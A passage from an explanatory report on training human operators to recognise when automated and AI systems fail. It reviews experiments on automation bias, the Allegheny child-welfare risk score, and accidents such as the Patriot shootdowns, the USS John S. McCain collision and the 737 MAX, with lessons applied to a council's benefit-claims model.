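Accuracy rose on nine of the 14 subjects, eight of which the lessons had mentioned. It fell on four that the lessons had not mentioned. Participants had learned that GPT-3.5 does well on sociology, and they seem to have assumed that moral scenarios were similar enough for it to do well on those too. They predicted failure on moral questions 16 times before the lessons and only three times afterwards. They had also learned that the model does badly at calculation, and apparently expected the same for statistics and machine learning.

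A caseworker who learns a model's failure patterns could apply them to cases they don't cover. If she is told that the model does badly with irregular income, she might doubt it on the claim of a salaried nurse who received one bonus. She might also hear that it does well with pensioners and stop checking its work on a pensioner who lets out a room. Lessons should therefore include cases that seem to fit a pattern but do not.

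The study is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. No control group answered the questions twice without lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions again. Because the questions were the same both times, the study didn't test whether people could apply the patterns to new ones. The participants were doctoral students in the researchers' own field and their friends. The researchers had first tried to recruit online, but in a six-person pilot they trusted only two people to have understood the task. If the task is that hard to explain, ordinary staff may not learn from the lessons as well as these participants did.

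The average gain may also come mostly from five of the 20 questions, which the researchers included to test whether people would notice that none of the taught patterns applied. Accuracy on these five rose from zero to 63%. If they counted towards the headline score, they added about 16 points to it, which is most of the average gain and possibly all of it. Participants may have learned mainly when to answer "uncertain", which is useful to an overseer but different from learning where GPT-3.5 fails.

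The measure also has the flaw that Stringham and colleagues find in final accuracy, which is that someone might knowingly use a doubtful answer when she has nothing better. They asked people whether they would use the AI, and someone with no better option could say yes while still doubting its answer. Whether the AI's answer would be right would have been a better question.

The best measure depends on what operators can do when they suspect an error. An exam candidate has no second source to check, so correctly predicting a failure may not help her at all, whereas a caseworker can use the prediction to decide which invoices to open. For operators who can check, prediction is the skill a course can teach, and there is a strong case for measuring it. It should not be the only measure, because a caseworker might identify the doubtful claims perfectly and still confirm the marks. The council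 would need to know which claims she picks for a full check and how many wrong and right outputs she then overrides. If it looked only at final decisions, a good lesson could seem useless because documents were missing from the files.

### Do stronger models leave anything to teach?

Teaching failure patterns can help only if the model has patterns worth teaching. On the school mathematics problems, GPT-4o had only one such pattern, compared with five for GPT-3.5. Among three models that Anthropic released in 2024, the two smaller ones had seven each and the largest, Claude 3 Opus, had four.

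Mozannar and colleagues had a similar difficulty with an earlier model. Before their 2021 experiment, they examined the errors that one of the best systems then available made on the same Wikipedia questions. They found only a few small areas of weakness, which is partly why they simulated an AI with bigger ones for the experiment.

Part of the decline occurs because Stringham and colleagues used the same error-ratio threshold for every model. Any model that improves across the board will have fewer groups above that threshold, but it may still fail ten times as often on one group as on the rest. The researchers also left out one mathematical skill with 0% accuracy to avoid distorting the analysis. An operator would want to hear about such a skill first, unless the zero came from a fault in the test.

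Even a highly accurate model can fail in ways that people can describe. Cabrera and colleagues collected reports on a model that detects whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses. The model was right more than 99% of the time, but developers who explored the reports still found consistent kinds of failure, and the model improved when the team collected more data on those failures.

One failure pattern is easier to remember than five, so a stronger model with fewer patterns could be easier to teach operators about, although the lesson may cover a smaller share of its errors.

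For an in-house system, the trend among general-purpose models may matter less than it appears. The council's model learned from one council's claims and cannot read payslips, so its trouble with irregular income will continue until someone adds data or inputs, even if chatbots elsewhere improve. If an organisation builds its system on a commercial language model, however, the failure patterns may change whenever the supplier replaces that model. In both cases, the team can sort the errors again after each change and drop a lesson once the pattern has gone.

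## Must operators experience failures, or is it enough to be told?

Lessons about a model's weaknesses usually combine a description of them with practice on cases the model got wrong, so it is hard to tell which of the two helps. Some experiments on older kinds of automation separate them better, because everyone was told that a machine might fail but only some people saw it fail before the test. The machines followed fixed rules, or a script in which the researchers had decided when the machine would be wrong, and did not use AI. But like the council's caseworker, the participants had to decide how closely to check an aid that was usually right.

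### Two missed alarms

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, put 24 engineering students in charge of a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps for dealing with it. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. Checking took attention away from two small side tasks they also had to do.

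The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the researchers told all of them that it might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten. The students recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback after each 20-minute practice unit, so the second group knew about the missed alarms.

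The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the last. One student did not follow the procedure, which left 23 for the analysis.

| Measure | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm showed | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
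| Failed to notice the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |

The gap at the first missed alarm was very large, although the percentages seem to represent only 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11. By the second missed alarm, the gap had almost disappeared. By then, the students who had only heard a warning had experienced a real failure, which evidently taught them what the others had learned in training. The benefit of training was that students learned this before a missed fault could do damage.

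That benefit may be greater at the council than in the simulation. When a student overlooked a fault, the plant's readings soon went out of range and revealed the mistake. The caseworker hardly ever learns that she has passed a wrong unmarked claim, so she could work for years without discovering a failure like the one that first made the students wary.

Experiencing missed alarms made no detectable difference to how students treated diagnoses. Regardless of the kind of practice they had, students opened on average about 60% of the readings relevant to verifying a diagnosis before accepting it. At the end, 74% of them followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost equal proportions in the two groups. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for the earlier, correct diagnoses, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

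In an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, students met wrong diagnoses during practice instead of missed alarms. They later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning, but they did not look at the plant more often while no alarm was showing.

People therefore seem to become more careful about the kind of failure they have experienced, not about the aid in general. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover every function of an automated system and the ways each can fail. The council's model has two functions in this sense, because caseworkers rely on it both when it marks a claim and when it does not. Wrong marks would be easier to use in a practice session, since investigators have already identified them. But caseworkers who practised only on wrong marks would probably examine marks more carefully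 and keep passing unmarked claims as before.

This narrowness is also an advantage. Students who had learned that the alarm was unreliable did not also start to doubt the diagnoses, which had so far been correct. A general loss of trust would have led them to waste time on checks that found nothing. Bahner and colleagues regard the ability to trust one function and doubt another as necessary for the right level of trust.

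The experiment had only 23 students, so the lack of a difference in commission errors is weak evidence that practice with missed alarms has no effect on those errors. A more important limitation for course design is that the warning was as general as one in an awareness course. The researchers did not tell anyone that the alarm would miss some faults and that the graphs therefore needed attention while the alarm was silent. The experiment compared a generic warning with the same warning plus specific experience, which leaves open whether a specific description would have worked as well as the experience.

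### One wrong diagnosis

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports a larger experiment on how little experience is enough. The 88 participants, all engineering students, used a revised version of the spacecraft simulation. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already reported the same experiment, so the two papers count as one result.

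This version of the aid diagnosed each fault and carried out the repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The students had already learned to diagnose faults by hand and passed a test. The researchers told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check a diagnosis before confirming it. For half of the students, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. All the students then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students accepted that final wrong diagnosis.

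| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| One wrong diagnosis at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

About a fifth of the students who had not previously experienced a failure made the commission error, compared with fewer than one in twenty of those who had. The difference is statistically significant but fragile, because only 11 people made the error. If one more student in the experienced group and one fewer in the other had followed the wrong diagnosis, the difference would no longer have been significant by the same test.

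Nearly all of the benefit also came from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, three students who had not experienced the early failure followed the wrong diagnosis, as did two who had. These numbers are too small to show whether the benefit lasted.

More encouragingly, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify correct diagnoses over the two-hour sessions, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap did not shrink measurably. But the stated trust of students who had seen the failure fell sharply afterwards and recovered slowly as the aid kept being right. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have made the lesson appear to be fading, even though the students' behaviour had hardly changed.

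Two hours is still a short time, since Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects develop over months or years in real work and that researchers have to compress them into an afternoon in the laboratory. The students were also unusually well prepared. Even those who had never seen the aid fail opened more than 90% of the necessary readings, perhaps because they had spent hours learning what each reading meant. Experiencing a single failure may help people less if they don't know how to check the aid.

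### Checking without noticing

Opening the right readings did not always stop students from following a wrong diagnosis. Of the 11 who followed the aid's final wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings, but five had. The simulation stopped as soon as a student decided, and the researchers asked what the readings had shown. Four of the five could not report them correctly. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis had been right, but it had been much lower. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and he could give no clear reason.

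Manzey and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in a first experiment, with 56 other students. Eighteen followed a wrong diagnosis, although 11 of them had opened all the information they needed to recognize the error. The students who caught the error slowed down when a reading did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer on the contradictory readings than on any others. The researchers compare this to looking at something without seeing it.

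Telling caseworkers to open the payslips would not prevent this kind of error. A caseworker could open them for every agency worker, glance at the uneven amounts and confirm the mark, and her check would look complete in a log of opened documents. She needs to know that the question is whether the payslips account for the income on the form. Asking her during practice what the payslips show, as well as whether she would confirm the mark, would reveal whether she had understood them.

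### Can training prevent automation bias?

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* seems to contradict these results, because its abstract states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey, who worked on all the spacecraft experiments described here, also co-wrote the review. He and his colleagues evidently saw no contradiction, since they cited the review in 2012 when they recommended that training give operators practical experience of failures.

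The results are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate". Every student in the spacecraft experiments was told to cross-check the aid, but many still followed it when it was wrong. Experience of failures reduced some errors but did not eliminate them. Two of the 11 students who had practised with missed alarms still overlooked the first one in the test. An organisation should therefore expect trained operators to miss some errors, and should not rely on a course as its only safeguard. The review also found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reader may help less than expected.

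A result from another process-control simulation fits less well with the idea that experiencing failures helps. Forty people trained for three hours with automation that was either fully or 50% reliable. They then worked for two and a half hours with automation that was either fully or 60% reliable. The automation's reliability in training had no strong effect on their later performance or complacency. Instead, people performed worse when the automation they were using at the time was unreliable, and became complacent when it was fully reliable.

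Part of the explanation may be that the test session was long enough for participants to learn from the failures in it. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the other students caught up after one missed alarm during the test. An advantage that existed only at the first failure would hardly show in results averaged over a long session with many failures. The participants could also choose among six levels of automation, and most preferred one that took over most of the work but left the decisions to them. That choice may have mattered more than anything they had learned in training. With 40 people spread over the different combinations of training and test, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

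If this explanation is right, experiencing failures in training is most valuable when failures on the job are rare or hidden, because training may be the only time operators knowingly encounter one. Operators soon learn from the job itself if failures are frequent and obvious, so practice beforehand protects them only against the first few.

### Telling controllers where a tool is weak

Participants in the spacecraft experiments were not told in which situations the aid was likely to fail. In *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, Masalonis (2003) tested the effect of giving air traffic controllers this information. The controllers used an automated tool to detect conflicts between aircraft in a real-time simulation. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so when some aircraft departed from their flight plans. Before the simulation, one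 group received a small amount of training on this difference in reliability.

The controllers who received the message understood it, since they trusted the tool less in the scenarios where it was weak. But they performed no better overall than the other group. They were more likely to report conflicts whether or not the conflicts were real, which signal detection theory calls a shift in criterion.

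This result counts against the argument that specific knowledge improves sensitivity while general warnings only make people warier. The training covered one specific tool and named the conditions under which that tool did badly, yet it had the effect one would expect from a general warning.

The likely reason is that controllers learned the tool could be wrong when some aircraft left their flight plans, but not how to tell its right judgements from its wrong ones in that scenario. They therefore had reason to suspect every judgement there, and they reported more conflicts of both kinds. A caseworker told that the model does badly with self-employed people would be in a similar position, unless she was also told to check its judgements against their invoices.

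The trained controllers also reported that, overall, they accepted the tool's judgements without question more often than the others did. This was mostly appropriate because the tool was usually right. Knowing where a tool is weak may let people relax where it is strong, which would help an operator with too little time to check everything. But this finding is based on controllers' self-reports, using a scale that was new at the time.

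### Should drivers learn limits or responsibilities?

Cars provide the most direct test of whether people need to know a system's limits at all. Many new cars have driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the vehicle in front, and steering that keeps the car in its lane. The driver must supervise these systems and take over when they cannot handle a situation. Most drivers receive no formal instruction in this and learn mainly by trial and error, according to AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2026), a summary of work by a US road-safety research organisation.

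There is some evidence that knowing a system's limits helps. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* cites a simulator study by Gaspar and colleagues in which the cruise control failed to detect an object ahead, and drivers who understood the system well responded faster than those who understood it poorly. It also cites Dickie and Boyle, who found that drivers who did not know the limits of cruise control, or were unsure of them, were more willing to use it beyond those limits. This second finding does not establish that teaching the limits would change behaviour, because cautious people may be more likely both to find out about the limits and to respect them.

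What a course emphasises can change how confident people feel about a system. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, reports an experiment in which 90 people received one of two introductions to the same car. Half learned that its system was called "AutonoDrive" and heard mostly about its capabilities. The others learned that it was called "DriveAssist" and heard more about its limitations and the driver's responsibility. The AutonoDrive group was more confident afterwards, and some of them were overconfident. The introductions differed in the name and in how much they said about limitations and responsibility, so the result does not show whether any one of these differences would have been enough to change people's confidence.

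DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) separated the last two in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, a study of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS). Each of their 61 participants watched one of two training videos, either one that taught situations in which the systems might not work or one that stressed that the driver must stay engaged in driving. Before and after the video, and again at least four weeks later, participants saw 16 clips filmed from a car's dashboard. In eight of them the driver needed to take over, and in the rest the system could cope. Participants said whether they would intervene and how much they trusted the system, and answered questions about what it could do.

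The groups did not differ significantly in knowing when the systems would fail, although the video on limitations might have been expected to help with that at least. They also did not differ significantly in intending to rely on the systems appropriately, or in trust where a takeover was necessary. The differences that did appear were unfavourable to the video on limitations. Straight after training, the people who had watched it trusted the systems less in clips where nothing was wrong. They were also biased towards saying that the systems would not work and towards taking control.

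The list of limits had thus moved the criterion, much as the briefing did for the air traffic controllers. This may be a general problem with such lists. If a driver is told that a system may fail in heavy rain, on sharp bends and near roadworks, but not how often, she has little reason to trust it in any of those conditions. An error ratio for each item would show her how often it fails.

Evidence from people driving in a simulator is even less favourable to teaching limitations. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024) compared training in limitations and training in responsibility with no training. Although the simulated car reminded drivers to keep their eyes on the road, those taught about their responsibility took fewer long glances at a side task, at least when nothing on the road suggested trouble ahead. Training in limitations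 brought no such benefit. According to DeGuzman, drivers taught about limitations also took over more slowly than those taught about responsibility and those with no training.

It is unclear why teaching people a system's limits would slow them down, but they may have hesitated while working out whether they had learned about the situation. The result also contrasts with the dashboard clips, where people who had watched the video on limitations were readier to say they would take control, which is evidently different from doing so in time.

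DeGuzman's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, which includes both experiments, gives two more reasons to doubt the value of listing limits. In a survey, knowing the limits had no significant effect on trust or intended reliance among drivers who had already used the systems. Interviews suggested that teaching limits could discourage people who had never tried the systems from using them.

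### What is left of the case for teaching limits?

The driving experiments are a serious objection to giving operators a long list of everything a system might get wrong. DeGuzman and Donmez argue that we can't expect drivers to learn and remember many limitations, especially when they don't have to take a course. Employers can require operators to take one, but operators are no better than drivers at remembering a long list.

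The objection is weaker against a short list for an operator who must choose what to check. A driver who watches the road already checks the whole drive. She sees the bend or the roadworks whether or not she has learned that they cause trouble, and she should nearly always respond by taking the wheel. Reminding her to pay attention may therefore give her most of the benefit of a list of limits. The caseworker has time to fully check only about 100 of 1,000 claims, and reminding her that she is responsible for all 1,000 does not help her choose which ones.

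The responsibility training, too, was more specific than a generic awareness course. It taught drivers what they themselves had to do while using a particular kind of system. The equivalent at the council would be knowing that a confirmed mark stops the rent money and that an override releases it. Part of the training also covered specific situations, and *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* reports additional benefits for the events it covered. DeGuzman notes that drivers spent more of their time in those events looking at the cues that gave early warning of trouble.

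These cues may be the most useful thing to carry over from cars to offices. An operator who has learned a limit knows that the system can fail, but she also needs a cue to know what to look at and a clear role to know what to do about what she sees. For the council, this suggests teaching fewer limits and attaching each one to a document and an action. "The model does badly with irregular income" is only a limit, while "If pay varies from week to week, compare the form with the payslips, and override the mark if they agree" also gives the caseworker a cue and something to do. The driving experiments did not test guidance of this kind against either of the videos, so their results are consistent with this suggestion but do not establish it.

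### Would experience work the same way with AI?

The faults in the spacecraft simulation were easier to check than many AI errors. Each had its own symptoms, and in the later version two to four readings were enough to verify most diagnoses. A student who checked properly could be almost certain whether the aid was right. An AI system that sorts benefit claims or job applications may give a wrong output with no symptoms, or with symptoms that only an investigation weeks later would reveal. Practice and written descriptions of failure patterns are both of little use to an operator who has no evidence to check.

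Operators also need to be able to recognise the failures they experience. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues saw the outcome of every treatment but kept following worthless labels, because they had no indication that a particular label was wrong. By contrast, an experimenter told the students who encountered missed alarms how well they had detected the faults. A caseworker who only uses the model for a month has experience like the physicians'. Showing her ten claims that the model got wrong, with the documents that prove it, would give her experience closer to the students'.

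A caseworker would need a long time to assemble such a collection on her own. The model is wrong on 8% of claims, so she would have to work through about 125 to meet ten errors, and she would not recognise all of them. Among self-employed people with irregular income, where the model is wrong on 40% of claims, 25 would be enough. Practising on a group where the model is known to do badly is therefore much quicker, but it makes the model seem to fail more often than it does. In the spacecraft experiment, one wrong diagnosis at the start sharply reduced trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. After a session full of errors, a caseworker could start overriding everything unless her trainer tells her the true error rate or includes enough claims that the model got right.

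It is less clear how far operators would apply the lesson to other kinds of cases. Students who met one kind of failure became careful about that kind only, but people who read descriptions of GPT-3.5's weaknesses applied them too widely, expecting it to fail at machine learning because it failed at arithmetic. The difference could lie in how they learned, since an experience is tied to particular circumstances while a phrase such as "does badly at calculation" is easy to extend to other tasks. Or it could lie in the material, because an alarm and a diagnosis are easier to tell apart than two academic subjects. To find out, researchers would have to teach the same AI weakness in both ways.

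The closest existing comparison for AI is the onboarding experiment with traffic lights, which could not separate the effect of descriptions from that of practice with feedback. The spacecraft experiments cannot separate them either, because no one was told anything more specific than a general warning. To do so, researchers would need to give one group a precise description of a model's weakness, another group practice on the errors themselves, a third group both, and a fourth only the general warning. They would also need to count the correct outputs that each group overrides, since the experiments with controllers and drivers suggest that a precise description can increase such overrides.

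## What has happened where operators did not know their own system?

Experiments let researchers control what people know about a system, but few of the participants had a supervisor, a backlog or a child's safety to worry about. Real workplaces have all of these pressures but rarely a comparison group. The closest real-world match to the council's model is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a risk score made for the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county began using it in August 2016.

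### A score for the child-welfare hotline

When a teacher or relative phones to report suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener takes the details and searches the county's records on the family. The screener then recommends whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending a caseworker to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. The county must investigate some reports, such as those of sexual abuse, but staff have to judge whether most reports need investigating.

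The tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20. In its original version, one statistical model estimated the probability that each child would be removed from home, and another estimated the probability that someone would report the child again. The software converted both probabilities to the 20-point scale and displayed only the highest score for any child on the report. A 17 could therefore mean that one child was likely to be removed from home, or only that someone was likely to report another child again.

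If any child scored at least 18 for removal, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the label, a supervisor could decide against an investigation by going through an override process and giving reasons.

### What the workers knew

In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors and watched most of them work. The AI tool the staff used had been in place for about five years, but most of them knew very little about how it worked or what data it used. They remembered being briefly taught, years earlier, how to run it and view the score. One screener asked the interviewer which factors the tool considered.

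The county had published documentation about the tool online but deliberately told its own workers little. The tool's designers and administrators worried that people who understood the model would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted.

The workers investigated the model themselves. They bet on what score a family would get, and discussed surprising results across the open office. Some ran the tool without one family member, added that person and ran it again to see how far the score moved. They reached a fairly good but incomplete picture:

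| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports about a family raise the score. | They did. |
| Younger alleged victims raise it. | Largely true. |
| More people on the report raise it. | More parents, victims and alleged perpetrators did, but more children lowered it. |
| A history with public services raises it. | Some records did, but a record of neurotic disorder lowered it slightly, and welfare records had not counted since November 2018. |
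| The allegation itself makes no difference (some workers). | The model had used broad categories of allegation since 2018. |

A half-right belief can do harm. A screener who thinks large families always get high scores might dismiss a high score for a family with five children, even though the number of children lowered the score.

The county feared that workers would adjust their entries to change the score, and secrecy did not entirely prevent this. One worker, guessing that the type of allegation affected the score, avoided entering too many allegations if they seemed likely to raise it unfairly.

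Workers also couldn't explain some of the tool's behavior. A supervisor described running the same report repeatedly and seeing the score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Such experiences led some staff to regard the tool as generally unreliable, which is less useful than knowing when it is unreliable.

### A score without a clear use

Workers were also unsure how to use the score. The tool forecast events over two years, while the screeners and supervisors mainly wanted to know whether a child was safe now. Its designers had intended the forecast to complement the workers' shorter-term assessments, but Kawakami and colleagues found that even staff who liked that idea did not know how to combine the two. One supervisor worried that screeners might take a high score as a sign of immediate danger.

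Workers had the most trouble with scores in the middle of the range, from about 10 to 14, and generally disregarded them, even though these were often the uncertain cases in which they would have welcomed help. This habit does not seem to be limited to one office. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that these caseworkers also ignored middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones.

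Instruction could have helped with some of this. A screener who knows that a score of 12 represents, say, a particular rate of removal within two years can at least compare the family with others. But some workers rejected using long-term risk to decide whether to investigate the current report. One screener pointed out that only the county can remove a child, so investigating a family inevitably makes removal more likely. Explaining the county's reasoning in a course would not resolve that objection.

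### When the scores were wrong

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a fault had been corrupting the tool's inputs. Database queries sometimes returned zero when the records contained another value, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. Most displayed scores were correct or close, but some were badly wrong.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with the scores the models produced from corrected inputs. Workers did not simply follow the displayed scores. Among reports displayed as 11 to 15, they selected for investigation almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, but only around 30% of the others. The results of the investigations suggest that they chose well. The county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score had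 been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

The evidence on scores that were too high is much weaker. Staff screened in 66% of all the reports displayed as mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. This difference is weak evidence of good judgement, because few reports were mislabelled. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) counted just 41 in a later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. The 57% is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 42% and 72%.

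The later paper also compared the wrongly labelled reports with similar reports that had no label. Workers seemed more likely to screen in the labelled ones, and the resulting investigations seemed less likely to end in help for the family. Neither result met the paper's standard for statistical significance, but together they are weak evidence of commission errors. This is consistent with the earlier figures, because workers may have doubted wrong labels more than right ones and still followed too many of them.

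The scoring errors were not random, since Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from a family's characteristics whether its score would be wrong. Families with scores that were too low may therefore have been in more danger than even the corrected score indicated, and workers may have responded to that danger without suspecting the score. Whether they suspected it makes no difference to the child, but the results show that people judged families well, not necessarily that they detected errors in a model.

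After the tool was introduced, the workers' decisions moved towards its assessments but remained partly independent of its mistakes. They screened in 77% of the reports that the corrected models placed in the mandatory group, up from 65% before, and 49% of the rest, down from 61%.

### Why the workers could compensate

Allegheny County is a counterexample to a simple argument for system-specific training, which is that people will follow a failing system if they have not learned how it fails. The county's screeners knew little about the model, and nobody could have warned them about the fault because it had not yet been found. Lessons based on validation files would probably have missed it too, since the models themselves worked and the error was in the live data.

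De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons for the workers' success. The workers had heard the caller's account and could still open the full records, which contained the history that the queries had dropped. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records themselves. The study was retrospective and could not test either explanation.

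The later observations by Kawakami and colleagues support the first. In one case, workers overrode a high score after noticing that it reflected a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the tool gave a low score because it lacked the caller's information that a worrying relative was visiting. Screeners also recognised "retaliation reports", in which separated parents repeatedly report each other and so drive up the score.

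Workers with this kind of information don't need to know that a model fails on custody disputes, because they can see the dispute. The council's caseworker is in the same position when she opens a payslip. But Allegheny's screeners gathered information about every family as part of taking the call, while she has time for a full check on only one claim in ten. She therefore has more need to know where the model tends to fail, so that she can choose which claims to check.

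Professional skill may be the less durable of the two protections. By the time of the interviews, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether people who started after its introduction would handle wrong scores as well as earlier staff did, and suggest that the answer should decide how much training new staff need in using other sources. The staff who caught the tool's errors in 2017 may have relied on experience of working without it, which later staff had no chance to gain.

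Workers' independent judgement also limited the tool's effect on racial disparities. Before the tool was introduced, workers screened in 68% of reports involving Black children and 59% of other reports. Afterwards they screened in 62% and 53%, so the gap stayed at nine points. If the county had investigated the same number of reports but chosen those with the highest displayed scores, the figures would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) summarises a separate analysis that also credits the workers with reducing the disparity in the scores. One worker dismissed a prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the current report.

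These findings do not show that the workers would have done better without a tool. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment (N = 4,681) in which child-protection teams could consult a risk score, in addition to their usual information, for a random selection of reported families. Access to the score improved children's wellbeing and roughly halved disparities in harm. The experiment varied access to the tool, not what workers knew about it, so it does not show whether better-informed teams would have achieved better results.

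### Pressure to agree

Knowing that a score is wrong helps only if the worker feels free to act on it. Several staff in Allegheny told Kawakami and colleagues that they sometimes agreed with the tool against their own judgement. An analytics team held monthly meetings on how often staff overrode mandatory labels. Nobody had named an acceptable rate, but some workers believed they had overridden too many labels in certain months. They feared that managers would accuse them of not using the tool.

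One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation. During the observations, the same screener saw a high score and switched from screening out to screening in, explaining "I have to recommend it", although the score was too low to trigger the mandatory rule. A clear explanation of the rule might have helped, but it would not have removed the sense that somebody was counting overrides.

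The county had given workers a text field for explaining overrides and commenting on the score. Some stopped writing in it because the replies only explained why the score was right. The county thus stopped getting reports from people who saw the tool's mistakes every week, such as those involving feuding parents, and the workers lost a chance to learn when they were wrong themselves. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, an override that draws suspicion and a comment that changes nothing are both close to pseudo-options.

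### The Patriot losses of 2003

In three well-known accidents, involving a missile system, a warship and an airliner, investigators found operators who did not know their system. The machines followed rules that engineers had written, unlike modern AI, and came with manuals from outside manufacturers. The cases are still useful because investigators examined what the operators had learned.

The Patriot is a US Army missile system that tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them and can fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that investigators found operators had followed the system's classification even though they had noticed that it was unreliable and that some displays were wrong. Evidently,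 operators who doubted the system in general still needed a way to tell whether a particular track was a missile or a friendly aircraft.

The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the missile battery's crew were fully trained, but that their training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. It had also taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Training was one of several causes the board identified. The software's criteria for classifying an object as a hostile missile were too broad, the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery was operating without its full communications equipment.

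*The Human Side of Automation*, by the Army researchers Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), attributed the friendly-fire incidents to misclassified tracks and argued that automation had turned operators into supervisors without anyone properly working out how to prepare them. A supervisor needs a mental model of the system, meaning an understanding of how it turns inputs into outputs. Designers make this harder to acquire when they automate everything they can and leave people an incoherent set of leftover tasks.

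Hawley and colleagues proposed training that would extend over an operator's whole career. Operators would train first to monitor the system and intervene, then to learn from its behaviour and adjust its settings, and finally to plan its use, with periods of real work between the stages. Hawley's team also called for changes to the design of the system, the aids on the operator's screen and the selection of staff. This is much more than a briefing on known errors, though a system that can shoot down aircraft justifies more preparation than one that sorts benefit claims.

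### The USS John S. McCain

In August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its captain had noticed the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the engines at once, and ordered a second sailor to take over the engines. While moving the engine controls to another station, the crew accidentally moved the steering there as well. The helmsman thought the ship had lost its steering. The sailor now at the controls slowed only one of the two propeller shafts, which helped turn the ship into the tanker's path.

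Several of the sailors on watch were on loan from the cruiser USS Antietam, which had a different steering system. The Navy found that nobody had trained them adequately for the differences, and that members of the bridge team lacked basic knowledge of how to transfer control between stations. They could not work out from general seamanship which station had the steering. This is the clearest of the three cases for system-specific training, because the steering worked throughout and somebody who knew the screens could have regained control.

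Even so, the US National Transportation Safety Board mainly criticized the Navy's oversight, which had allowed insufficient training and inadequate operating procedures. It also found that the touch-screen controls made mistakes more likely. The ship was in a backup mode that let crew at one station take the steering without the agreement of crew at the other. The board recommended that bridge crews show that they are proficient in every function of the system, including transfers of control. The Navy decided to replace touch-screen throttles with physical ones.

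### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of the 737 MAX had no opportunity to learn about MCAS, software Boeing had added that contributed to two crashes. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. The pilots' manuals did not explain it, and pilots who already flew the previous 737 needed only a short computer-based course for the new one. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS activate repeatedly on a Lion Air flight. The crew could not work out what was happening, and all 189 people on board died.

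Indonesian investigators criticised the missing information, the design's dependence on a single sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond, and maintenance mistakes. After the crash, Boeing and the US regulator directed pilots to an existing procedure for switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS controlled. Boeing also told airlines about MCAS.

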